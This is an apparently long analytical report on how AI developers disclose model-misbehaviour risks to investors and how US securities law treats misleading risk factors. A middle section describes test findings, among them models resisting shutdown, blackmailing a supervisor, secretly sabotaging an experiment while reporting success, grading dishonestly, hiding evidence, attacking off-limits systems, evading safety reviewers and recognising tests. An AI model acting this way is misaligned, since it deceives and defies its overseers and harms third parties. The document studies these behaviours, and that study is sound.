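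Microsoft is also exposed through its investment in OpenAI. It holds 25% of OpenAI and has committed $13 billion in funding, according to Game Industry Library's *Microsoft 10-K FY2026* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's latest annual report. Microsoft (2026) reported net income of $35.8 billion for the quarter to June 2026, or $35.3 billion excluding the OpenAI investment, so the investment added about $0.5 billion to profit. The growth rates in the same announcement imply that the investment reduced profit by roughly $1.6 billion a year earlier.

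Investors can use these figures to follow how the stake affects Microsoft's accounts each quarter. The figures don't show how much of Microsoft's revenue depends on OpenAI's models. That dependence could be the larger risk if a serious incident forced OpenAI to withdraw a model.

SpaceX rents computing capacity to a competitor, Anthropic. It warned that some of its computing customers may not generate enough cash and may rely on outside capital to pay their bills, but it didn't say that Anthropic was one of them. If misbehaviour by Claude led to lawsuits or a halt in sales, SpaceX could lose revenue from Anthropic. The warning covers only customers' ability to pay, not how a model's behaviour could affect it.

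The first company-specific risk Alphabet lists for 2025 is that advertisers may spend less or that new technologies may block or weaken its ads. The company earned more than 70% of its revenue from online advertising that year. Torre News' *Alphabet calls out new AI-related risks* (2026) reported in February that the annual report identified new risks from AI, including its potential effect on advertising. AI can affect advertising even when it works perfectly, because a user who gets a complete answer from a chatbot may have less reason to click on an ad.

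The risk section in Alphabet's *Form 10-K* (2026) starts on page 9 and ends by page 23, so it is at most 15 pages long, about a sixth of the length of Anthropic's. This is partly because Alphabet's document is an annual report and Anthropic's is a prospectus. Alphabet has reported to investors for two decades and has less need to explain itself, whereas Anthropic was introducing its business to the public for the first time.

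Risk factors in annual reports can also become outdated quickly. Alphabet's annual report covers the year to December 2025, and its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter refers readers to the risk factors in that report. A company must disclose material changes to its risk factors in its quarterly reports, but the company itself initially decides whether a new model or test finding counts as one.

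### OpenAI's missing risk factors

OpenAI has no public risk factors to compare with these because, as of late September, it had filed only confidentially. It publishes system cards and incident reports, but it chooses their form and does not write them to meet Item 105. Investors can get stock-market exposure to OpenAI by buying Microsoft shares, but Microsoft's disclosure about it is a short reference to a strategic partner.

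Before a public offering, OpenAI would have to publish its prospectus and the earlier drafts. Readers could then compare the versions, as they can with SpaceX's, and see whether the warnings about OpenAI's models became stronger or weaker during the SEC's review.

### AI risk factors across the S&P 500

Most large American companies don't develop frontier models, but 72% of the S&P 500 warned about AI in 2025. *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (Lee, 2025) describes the study behind this figure, in which The Conference Board, a business research organisation, examined companies' annual reports.

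Reputation was the most common category, at 38% of companies, followed by cybersecurity at 20%. The more detailed counts are much smaller:

| Warning | Companies |
|---|---|
| AI projects may fail to deliver what the company promised | 45 |
| Mistakes by AI that deals directly with customers | 42 |
| AI strengthens cyberattacks | 40 |
| Handling of sensitive data | 24 |
| Weak security at AI and cloud suppliers | 18 |

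About 190 companies (38%) cited a risk to their reputation. The table lists three kinds of reputational warning (failed projects, mistakes in front of customers and handling of sensitive data), which total 111. Even if no company was counted twice, roughly 80 companies cited reputation without giving any of these reasons. Some may have had other specific reasons, but the gap suggests that many warnings were quite general.

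None of the categories Lee reports is about a model resisting its operator. This is unsurprising for a retailer or a bank, which would usually get its models from a supplier. The 18 companies that warned about suppliers come closest, but they were concerned that someone might compromise a supplier's security. A supplier's model that misbehaved without being attacked would not fit that description well.

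The headline figure also measures only whether a company mentioned AI risk, so a single vague sentence and Anthropic's many pages would each count as one disclosure. Lee cautions that companies often compare their wording with their peers', so the counts don't necessarily show which risks they consider most serious. The increase from 12% to 72% could reflect wider use of AI, imitation, or a growing fear of lawsuits, and the percentages alone don't show how much each contributed.

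### Why the wording differs

Differences in business model explain much of why the companies emphasize different risks. Alphabet emphasizes risks to advertising, which brings in most of its revenue. SpaceX owns the social network X, where Grok's images spread in public, so it has good reason to discuss offensive content and regulators. Anthropic sells models that do long tasks for businesses, and a model that exceeds its instructions directly threatens those sales.

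This doesn't fully explain SpaceX's silence on loss of control. SpaceX is also pursuing AI for software development through a partnership with the coding company Cursor, and it mentions agents in its risk factors. Customers would care whether such an agent stopped when told to.

AI's **share of the business** also depends on the measure. SpaceX's AI unit had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, about 17% of the company's $4.69 billion, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). The unit includes X, so the share from AI products was smaller still. But AI accounted for $7.7 billion of SpaceX's $10.1 billion in capital spending, or 76%, so investors had ample reason to want to know what could go wrong with the models.

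The argument from size is stronger for Microsoft. If an AI agent caused damage that cost its developer $1 billion, the loss would equal about 3% of Microsoft's quarterly profit, but about 21% of SpaceX's quarterly revenue. Microsoft's shares held by outside investors were worth $3.6 trillion at the end of 2025, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026). A loss must be enormous to be material to a company of that size, although damage to customers' trust could cost far more than the initial $1 billion.

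**Copying from peers** may explain why other companies' filings resemble one another, but it can't by itself explain why Anthropic's differs. Misuse, bias, inaccurate output and regulation are established categories, and lawyers can find tested wording for each. There was little comparable wording for a model that tries to avoid shutdown before Anthropic's prospectus became public. Lawyers for other developers can now adapt the prospectus's wording.

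The best explanation for the gap between Anthropic and SpaceX may be what each company had already said about safety. Anthropic had published test findings on such behaviour in its system cards before it sold shares. If it had left the subject out of its prospectus, a shareholder who later lost money could have cited the company's own research as evidence that it knew of the risk. A developer that has published less has fewer statements to reconcile with its filing. Anthropic's management may also consider the risk more serious than SpaceX's does, and the wording of two prospectuses is too little evidence to tell these motives apart.

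If this explanation is right, a developer that tests its models thoroughly and publishes the results may have to give investors a more alarming list of risks than one that tests less, even if its models are safer. SpaceX's first annual report and OpenAI's prospectus will offer some evidence of whether companies copy each other's warnings. If both companies adopt warnings about self-preserving behaviour soon after Anthropic, without publishing new test findings of their own, copying would be a more plausible reason than a sudden change in their models.

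## What tests have shown about the named behaviours

Researchers have seen AI models resist shutdown, attempt blackmail and conceal information in controlled tests. Most of these results come from invented situations, and how often models misbehave depends heavily on the details of the test. In one test, a more forceful instruction cut how often a model resisted shutdown from 67% to 2%. Newer models tend to misbehave less often, but they also recognise tests more often, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

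### Resisting shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research tested whether 13 leading models would let an operator switch them off. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls this the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far. Each model worked through a list of maths problems and ran a command to get the next one. Partway through, the researchers told the model that requesting the next problem would start a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

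The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the instruction made clear that it should shut down even if this interrupted its task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the researchers stated that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

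Critics blame the models' resistance on ambiguous instructions. The researchers had asked the models to finish the problems and then announced an interruption, without saying which mattered more. This explanation fits the results for GPT-5 and o3 well, but it fits Grok 4's less well because that model kept resisting after the researchers had said explicitly which instruction took priority.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, then tried further clarifications on three leading models. Resistance disappeared when the team explained that the way to shut down was to keep requesting problems, so some models may have understood the order without knowing how to obey it. Resistance also disappeared when the team said the purpose of the shutdown was to wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one. That message would have given a model trying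 to preserve itself more reason to resist, so the result counts against self-preservation as the explanation.

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations. He considers Palisade's experiment weak evidence about dangerous situations because it was one study of one task in which resistance did no significant harm. Most of the resistance to clear instructions also came from one of the 13 models.

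The reason an agent keeps running after a stop command makes little difference to the customer. It matters more to the developer, because an unclear instruction is much easier to fix than a goal the model acquired in training. Grok 4's results also suggest that a company's warnings are a poor guide to how its models perform in tests. Grok 4 resisted shutdown the most under clear instructions, yet SpaceX's prospectus doesn't mention resistance to shutdown. xAI has since released newer versions, which may behave differently.

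### Blackmail

Anthropic described its best-known blackmail test in the 2025 system card for Claude 4. As Thorstad recounts it, Claude could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

The researchers who ran the test also studied other companies' models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which frontier models from across the industry took harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. A Claude model had attempted blackmail in a simulation the year before Anthropic told investors that its models "could" behave this way.

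The main objection is that the scenario left the model few alternatives. The researchers gave it a threat, a deadline and a damaging secret about the person responsible for the threat, so an experienced reader could predict how the story would continue. On this view, the test shows how a model continues a contrived story, and the resulting rate is weak evidence of how it would behave in a real office.

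One reply is that the model could always have accepted the shutdown, which was a harmless option. Another is that such a test can show that a failure is possible without measuring how common it is. Lynch and colleagues describe their newer simulations as "early warning signs" and advise caution about the rates, because they were looking for failures. They also adjusted the scenarios to the models, so a model with a low rate may not have been tested on the version most likely to make it misbehave.

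Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, in later system cards and in separate research. The same result on a new test would be more informative. The original scenario is now famous, so developers can train against it and models may recognise it.

An autonomous agent has tried to coerce someone outside the laboratory, with no shutdown threat or secret affair involved. Lynch and colleagues cite the case of a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib who rejected an agent's proposed code. The agent published a personal attack on him to try to make him reverse the decision. The case makes the behaviour harder to dismiss as a product of one artificial scenario, although it was not strictly blackmail.

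A model can also help a user blackmail someone, which is misuse. In one of the 2026 simulations, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member into a vote.

### Concealing and manipulating information

Lynch and colleagues tested whether models would secretly sabotage work they disagreed with. They placed each of 12 models in a fictional AI company as an agent responsible for a training experiment. The agent had objected to the experiment on ethical grounds, and the team had overruled it. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times per model, and another AI model, GPT-5.5, classified the results.

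Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of its 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. In one run it made the experiment ineffective, reported that the experiment had completed successfully, and admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, hid an intervention once. The other ten models, including five Claude models, hid nothing in 200 runs.

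Many models openly overrode the team. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped or changed the work without authorisation in 13 runs, but told the team it had done so. An open intervention is much easier to correct than a secret one, though a business may still be unhappy that an agent it pays for can override its decisions.

A model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 16%, by the statistical method the researchers used for their error bars. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11 failures are compatible with any rate from about 34% to 74%. Lynch and colleagues say 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs in a model, but too few to rank the models.

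#### Dishonest grading

In a second experiment, Lynch and colleagues tested whether models grade other models honestly, and the results were worse for Claude. They used 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused its operator's instructions. The grader had to say whether the model had complied, and the correct answer was always no.

The researchers told the grader that a correct answer would help train future models not to refuse in this way. Claude Mythos Preview then gave the wrong answer in 85.6% of 90 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 74.4%. In many of the wrong answers, the model acknowledged the refusal in its written reasoning and then argued that an honest label would do harm.

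Models from other developers did much better. GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers in 11.1% of attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1%. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the researchers chose the transcripts' topics, AI welfare and mass surveillance, because Claude models tend to treat them as morally important. Other companies' models might be just as dishonest about other topics.

Comparing each model with itself avoids this problem. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the *wrong* answer would discourage refusals, Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 16.7% and Opus 4.8's to 3.3%, although the transcripts and correct answers were the same. The models were evidently able to grade the transcripts correctly, and how they expected the grade to be used changed their answers.

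One objection to such tests is that they leave a model no acceptable alternative to dishonesty. In one version of the experiment, the researchers let the grader decline to answer, which greatly reduced the dishonesty. Most Claude models usually declined, but several still gave the wrong answer, at rates from 4.4% of attempts for Mythos Preview to 26.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic's prospectus mentions AI systems that behaved in misaligned ways while assessing other models. The grading experiment shows one form this can take.

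#### Concealment for a user

Models may also conceal information because a user asks them to. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, a founder who was closing his company asked an agent to tidy up its files, including a record of a $35,000 transfer to himself. The researchers counted how often the agent altered company records in a way that could hide evidence against him:

| Model | Runs with altered records, out of 20 |
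|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 sometimes made the opposite mistake. In one run it warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. Under the published rules of both OpenAI and Anthropic, the model should refuse further help in such a case. Deceived investors could sue the developer in the first situation, and its own customer could sue it in the second, especially if the model had misread the evidence.

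Newer models haven't improved on every measure. *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (Axios, February 2026) reported on tests in which Anthropic told Claude Opus 4.6 to pursue one narrow objective single-mindedly. The model seemed more willing to manipulate or deceive other participants than earlier models from Anthropic and other developers.

### Ignoring barriers and entering other systems

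OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its most capable broadly deployed model. It did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on most of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran the data-falsification test, and OpenAI ran the others in the table.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around an automated safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
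| Trying to get around an access barrier or warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking off-limits systems during very hard cybersecurity tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causing unintended harm in workplace tasks, under the default rules | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Falsifying data in a research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol range from about one in 740 to almost two in three. The lowest comes from 54,218 real coding tasks that OpenAI's employees had given its models, and the highest from situations in which researchers had just placed a barrier in the model's way. Quoting only one of these figures could make the model look either harmless or almost uncontrollable.

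OpenAI ran several of these tests without the safeguards that protect the public product. This is a sensible way to study the model itself, but the results may overstate what a customer would see. OpenAI also warns that a rate of zero doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere. In the cybersecurity test, for example, the researchers planted only two off-limits services.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found failures that OpenAI's own cybersecurity test hadn't. AISI gave Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity tasks in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), the model attacked outside targets, for instance by trying to get malicious code accepted into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). AISI simulated all the targets.

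As in the shutdown experiments, clearer instructions greatly reduced the problem, so customers can benefit from writing precise limits for their agents. But many will leave something out, and the 12% rate may be a better guide to how Astra treats limits that customers considered too obvious to state.

### Recognising a test

Astra's low rates of misbehaviour are less reassuring because the model often expressed awareness that it was being tested. OpenAI reports that Apollo found this in 41.1% of Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% of Astra's runs at the maximum setting. Apollo had only three days to do the testing and concluded that the low rates weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

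OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary published with the model, states that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but doesn't mention this limitation. Someone who read only the summary would be more confident in the model than the organisation that tested it was.

OpenAI tried to measure how much evaluation awareness had affected results on its simulated coding tasks. Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. In tasks where neither model voiced it, Astra still had about 57% fewer instances of serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, so voiced awareness doesn't explain the improvement. But a model may recognise a test without writing this down, and researchers have no simple way to count such cases.

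Models' written reasoning is becoming less useful as evidence. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The newsletter Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra secretly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it". OpenAI's evidence on this comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows that the model can do so, but not that it tends to without being told.

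The same trend appears in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports better results than for Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment and "significantly higher" voiced evaluation awareness than in prior models.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In the sabotage experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 7 of the 12 runs (58%) in which it voiced such a suspicion, and in 4 of the 8 runs (50%) in which it didn't. The difference is too small, and the runs too few, to show that voicing suspicion had any effect.

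Awareness of being tested could even make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and it may have attacked the targets partly because it thought they weren't real. If so, the test would overstate the danger to real companies. But AISI points out that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted. A model that attacks only targets it believes are fake could still harm real ones by mistake.

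### Anthropic's misalignment rating

Anthropic also summarises its evidence in periodic risk reports, which rate the danger from its models in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible".

Anthropic kept to this view as its models became more capable. It observed that Claude Mythos Preview was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and that earlier versions of the model had, in rare cases, actively obscured what they were doing, but it did not think these behaviours significantly raised the risk of serious harm. In July 2026, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model,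 as very low. It reported no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5.

Three weeks later, Anthropic raised its broader estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The August report also covered models the public cannot use, including an internal one called Model 2, so the two ratings aren't directly comparable.

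thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sets out the reasoning behind the new rating. Anthropic argued that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe misalignment across many situations would probably have shown up by now, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds. On this argument alone the risk would still be very low. Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain of the argument.

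thezvi agrees with the rating but finds parts of the argument weak. The evidence that models lack covert abilities comes mostly from tests, and a model that had such abilities might use them to distort the tests. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour in time. Its models had broken into real websites during tests, and the company found out only when it reviewed old records after events at OpenAI.

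According to Axios, Anthropic is also "less confident" in its assessment of Model 2 than it was in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer register increases in capability.

The rating covers catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour and excludes honest mistakes, such as careless code, so "low" does not mean a low risk to investors' money. An agent that misunderstood a request and deleted the records of a hundred business customers could cause expensive lawsuits without affecting the rating. The words also have no published scale, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the step from "very low" to "low" means that the risk rose by half or tenfold.

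### From a test rate to a yearly loss

A test rate is the share of runs in which a model misbehaves once researchers have put it in a particular situation. To estimate a yearly loss, an investor would also need to know how often customers' agents get into that situation, how often safeguards fail to stop the misbehaviour, and how often it then costs the company a serious amount of money.

In an example with invented numbers, Model A misbehaves in half of its tests, but those tests imitate a very rare situation. Model B misbehaves in one test in a thousand, but its tests imitate a situation that agents meet every day.

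| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks per year | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Tasks that resemble the test | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Such situations per year | 100 | 1 million |
| Test rate | 50% | 0.1% |
| Cases of misbehaviour per year | 50 | 1,000 |
| Cases that safeguards miss (10%) | 5 | 100 |
| Serious losses per year (1 in 50 missed cases) | 0.1 | 2 |

Model A would cause a serious loss about once in ten years, and Model B about twice a year. Model B would therefore be 20 times as costly, although a newspaper would probably write about Model A, whose test rate is 500 times higher.

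The result for Model A also depends heavily on the share of tasks that resemble the test, which laboratory tests cannot measure. If that share were one in 100,000 instead of one in 10 million, Model A would cause ten serious losses a year. Developers are better placed than investors to estimate the share because they can observe how customers use their models, but even they would find it difficult when the behaviour is rare or the model conceals it.

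Some tests come closer to ordinary use. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, Astra's rate of serious misbehaviour corresponds to about 630 cases per million tasks. Because the tasks came from real work, an investor doesn't have to guess how often such situations arise. But the tasks came from OpenAI's own employees, and OpenAI considers the results more useful for judging risk inside the company than for measuring the safety of the public product. The figure also counts actions flagged by an automated monitor, including changing a safeguard or using a password without permission. Most of these actions would probably do a customer little or no harm.

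Test rates are more useful for comparisons. If a developer runs the same test under the same conditions on two versions of a model, a much lower rate in the newer version is some evidence of improvement, unless that version is just better at recognising the test. Tests can also show which precautions work. Explicit instructions sharply reduced resistance to shutdown in Palisade's experiment and attacks on outside targets in AISI's.

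Even a correct average could mislead an investor about the worst year. The calculation assumes that losses are independent, but all of a developer's customers may use the same model, with the same flaw. An average of 0.1 losses a year could mean one loss every ten years, or none for a thousand years and then 100 in one week, after an update that every customer received at once. The second pattern might bankrupt a company that could afford the first.

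## When a warning that something "may" happen becomes misleading

A warning that something "may" happen can mislead investors if the company knows it has already happened. Suppose a homeowner tells a buyer that the roof "may leak in heavy rain" when it leaked the week before. The warning is true, but the buyer will probably conclude that the roof has not leaked. US courts have applied this reasoning to risk factors, though they disagree about how broadly it applies. The leading cases concern stolen data and contaminated chicken, so it is unclear how a court would treat a behaviour that an AI developer has seen only in its own tests.

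### The four questions

The SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids false statements of material fact. It also forbids leaving out a material fact if the omission makes something else the company said misleading. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence alone does not break this rule. A shareholder has to identify a statement that the missing fact turned into a half-truth. For a risk factor, this comes down to four questions:

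1. What exactly did the company warn of?
2. What did it know when it filed the document?
3. Had the risk already come about?
4. Would the missing fact have mattered to a reasonable investor?

A shareholder who sues under Rule 10b-5 must also show that the company meant to deceive investors or was deliberately reckless (scienter), and that the deception caused a loss.

Most of the important rulings come early in a lawsuit, when the company asks the court to dismiss the case and the judge assumes the shareholders' allegations are true. Shareholders who win at this stage can continue the case but have not yet proved their allegations.

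### Alphabet's software bug

Alphabet warned in its February 2018 annual report that cybersecurity problems could harm its business. Google later discovered a bug in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data to outside developers. According to the shareholders' complaint, as summarised in Justia's *Rhode Island v. Alphabet, Inc* (2021), the company chose to conceal the discovery. Alphabet then stated in its next quarterly report that there had been "no material changes" to its risk factors. The Wall Street Journal revealed the bug later that year, and the share price fell.

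The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, let the shareholders' case go ahead. Alphabet's annual report had been unobjectionable when the company filed it. But *Hypothetical Risk Factors* (2021), a note for securities lawyers, points out that a risk that was hypothetical in February had become real by the time of the quarterly reports. The court ruled that warnings that mention only future risks can mislead if they don't alert readers that "some of these risks may already have come to fruition" (quoted in *SCOTUS Won't Hear Alphabet's Appeal*, Jim Hamilton's World of Securities Regulation, 2022).

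The court relied on SEC guidance about cybersecurity to assess materiality. Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit revives Alphabet securities fraud lawsuit* explains that, under this guidance, companies should consider possible harm to their reputation and customer relationships, and the chance of lawsuits or investigations, as well as financial results. An AI developer could hardly argue that a model's behaviour is immaterial just because it has not yet cost any money.

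Google said it had found no evidence that any developer had abused the bug. The court still let the shareholders' case proceed, so a company may have to disclose a serious weakness even if nobody has exploited it. This part of the ruling is the closest to the situation of an AI developer with a worrying test result.

### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

Around 270,000 people installed a personality quiz on Facebook that also collected data about their friends. The quiz's creator sold data on tens of millions of users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The Guardian reported the sale in December 2015, and Facebook privately asked the firm to delete the data. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook still told investors that failing to prevent improper access to user data "could result in the loss or misuse of such data".

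The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2023 that the shareholders had adequately alleged that Facebook's warnings about misuse were misleading. They alleged that Facebook knew of the misuse before it filed, so its warnings "directly contradicted" what it knew, according to The D&O Diary's *Ninth Circuit Revives in Part Facebook Privacy-Related Suit* (2023). Justia's *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc* (2023) similarly summarises the court as holding that the risk was no longer hypothetical because the misuse had already occurred.

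Facebook's warnings were mostly about harm to its business, and in early 2017 the scandal had done little visible damage. The share price fell almost 7% only on 19 March 2018, the first trading day after newspapers reported the full story. The court still thought that presenting the misuse itself as hypothetical could mislead investors, even if nobody yet knew how much it would cost the company.

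The first question in the test also limited the shareholders' claims. In *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc* (2023), the Ninth Circuit rejected challenges to Facebook's warnings about security breaches and about the public no longer finding its products "useful, reliable, and trustworthy". Those warnings were unrelated to Cambridge Analytica, and the shareholders had not alleged that those risks had come about. Similarly, if an AI developer's model had already entered a stranger's computer system, shareholders could challenge the developer's warning about unauthorised access, but not necessarily its warning about blackmail.

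Facebook took the case to the Supreme Court, where the U.S. Department of Justice supported the shareholders on this point. The department argued that risk factors can "falsely imply that the warned-of risks have not already materialized". The Court heard the arguments but dismissed the appeal in November 2024 without deciding it, so the Ninth Circuit's ruling stands.

The case then returned to the trial court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which had to consider whether Facebook had intended to deceive. The judge let the claims about the original sale of data continue in *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2026). Facebook had argued that nobody would try to deceive the public through risk factors "buried in a voluminous SEC filing drafted by lawyers". The judge replied that companies file annual and quarterly reports precisely to inform the market.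 That reasoning would also apply to a 93-page risk section.

### The narrower view

Other courts have been more willing to read a risk factor as a statement only about the future. In the best-known example, investors sued Yum! Brands, the owner of KFC, after reports that tests had found excessive drug residues in chicken from KFC suppliers in China. They said Yum had presented food safety as a future risk when the problem already existed.

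The appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, rejected the claim. Katten's *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability* quotes the court as writing that risk disclosures are "inherently prospective in nature". On this view, a risk factor is a warning about what might harm an investment, not a statement about what is harming it now.

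Two features of the ruling limit its reach. The court marked the opinion by McKeague (2015), in *Arun Bondali v. Yum! Brands, Inc*, as not recommended for full publication, so later judges in the circuit don't have to follow it. The investors also failed to allege facts showing that the food safety risk had come about, according to The Race to the Bottom's *Bondali v. Yum! Brands, Inc*. They might therefore have lost in the Ninth Circuit too.

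The Sixth Circuit reached a similar conclusion in a published ruling on Root, a car insurer that went public in 2020. Shareholders argued that Root should have said its marketing strategy "was" affecting its results, not that it "could". A&O Shearman's *Sixth Circuit Affirms District Court's Dismissal* reports that the court disagreed and added that the statement was "not a sham warning". This implies that some warnings are shams, and a warning that describes a disaster as merely possible when the company knows it has already happened would probably be one.

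Alphabet claimed in its petition to the Supreme Court that six appeals courts were split over whether risk factors must cover the past. Facebook's shareholders later denied that there was any real conflict, because no appeals court had given risk factors complete immunity. The shareholders seem closer to the truth. The courts differ mainly in how readily they take "could" to imply that something has not happened yet, and a company with a serious incident to hide would be unwise to rely on that difference. Anthropic is based in San Francisco, so a federal lawsuit against it could well end up in the Ninth Circuit, which draws that inference most readily.

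Lawyers have tried to prevent this inference with a disclaimer. After the Alphabet ruling, Mondaq's *Derisking Your Risk Disclosures* advised companies to state that disclosing a risk does not imply that it has yet to materialise. SpaceX's prospectus contains similar wording. The disclaimer probably helps with small or routine events, since investors have been told not to read anything into the word "may". It is less likely to help a company that knew of one large and specific event, because a general statement that some risks may have occurred does not identify which ones.

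### Two settlements with the SEC

The SEC can also bring its own cases. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had presented the misuse of user data as hypothetical for more than two years after learning that user data had been sold to Cambridge Analytica. The SEC based its charges on the same annual report that the shareholders were challenging.

In 2024 the technology services company Unisys agreed to pay $4 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about cyberattacks. According to the SEC, Unisys had described such attacks as a hypothetical risk even though it knew of two intrusions connected with the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers spread malicious code through a widely used software product. The intruders had taken gigabytes of data from Unisys.

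Neither company admitted or denied the SEC's findings, and no court tested them. Two of the five commissioners dissented in the Unisys case because they worried that companies would fill their risk factors with trivial past events to avoid being accused later of hiding something. An AI developer runs thousands of tests, so its list of such events could be very long.

### What changes in a first share sale

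Alphabet and Facebook had been public for years when they made the disputed statements. A company selling shares to the public for the first time faces stricter liability under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers false or misleading registration statements.

| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Any made in connection with buying or selling shares | The registration statement, including the prospectus |
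| Intent | Shareholder must show intent or deliberate recklessness | Not required |
| Missing facts | Only those that make a statement misleading | Those, and any material fact that SEC rules required |
| Cause of the loss | Shareholder must prove it | Company can reduce damages by proving other causes |
| Possible defendants | Those who made the statement | The company, its directors, those who signed, and the underwriters |

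The directors and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can defend themselves by showing that they investigated the statements with reasonable care, but the company has no such defence.

Damages depend mainly on how far the share price falls. If an investor buys a share in the offering at $100 and it is worth $70 when the lawsuit begins, damages start at $30. The company can reduce that amount by proving that part of the fall had another cause, such as a general slump in technology shares.

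Section 11 doesn't require intent, which matters particularly for AI developers because they can discover misbehaviour long after it occurred, as Anthropic did with its models' intrusions into real websites. If a developer's logs recorded a serious shutdown failure that nobody noticed until after the share sale, the developer could answer a Rule 10b-5 claim by saying it didn't know. A shareholder could still argue under Section 11 that the prospectus was misleading, and the developer's ignorance would be no defence.

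Section 11 also covers facts that the company left out altogether, if SEC rules required it to include them. Item 105 is such a rule, so a developer that never mentioned shutdown resistance could be liable if the risk was material.

The safe harbor that Congress created in 1995 to protect companies' forward-looking statements excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. It therefore doesn't cover Anthropic's prospectus, though it can cover the company's later reports.

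Companies can still rely on the older "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which a prediction doesn't mislead if it comes with warnings meaningful enough for a reasonable investor to understand the risk. In the Root case, the Sixth Circuit confirmed that the doctrine still applies to registration statements and initial public offerings, as the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* notes.

The doctrine protects statements about the future, so it does little to protect statements about things that have already happened. A federal judge in New York illustrated this limit with a hiker who warns his companion that there might be a ditch ahead when he knows that the Grand Canyon is a foot away.

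### Opinions and Hubinger's estimate

Much of what a developer says about AI risk is opinion, since nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe that has never occurred. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court explained how Section 11 treats opinions. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had written in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. Investors sued after the government accused the company of taking kickbacks from drug makers.

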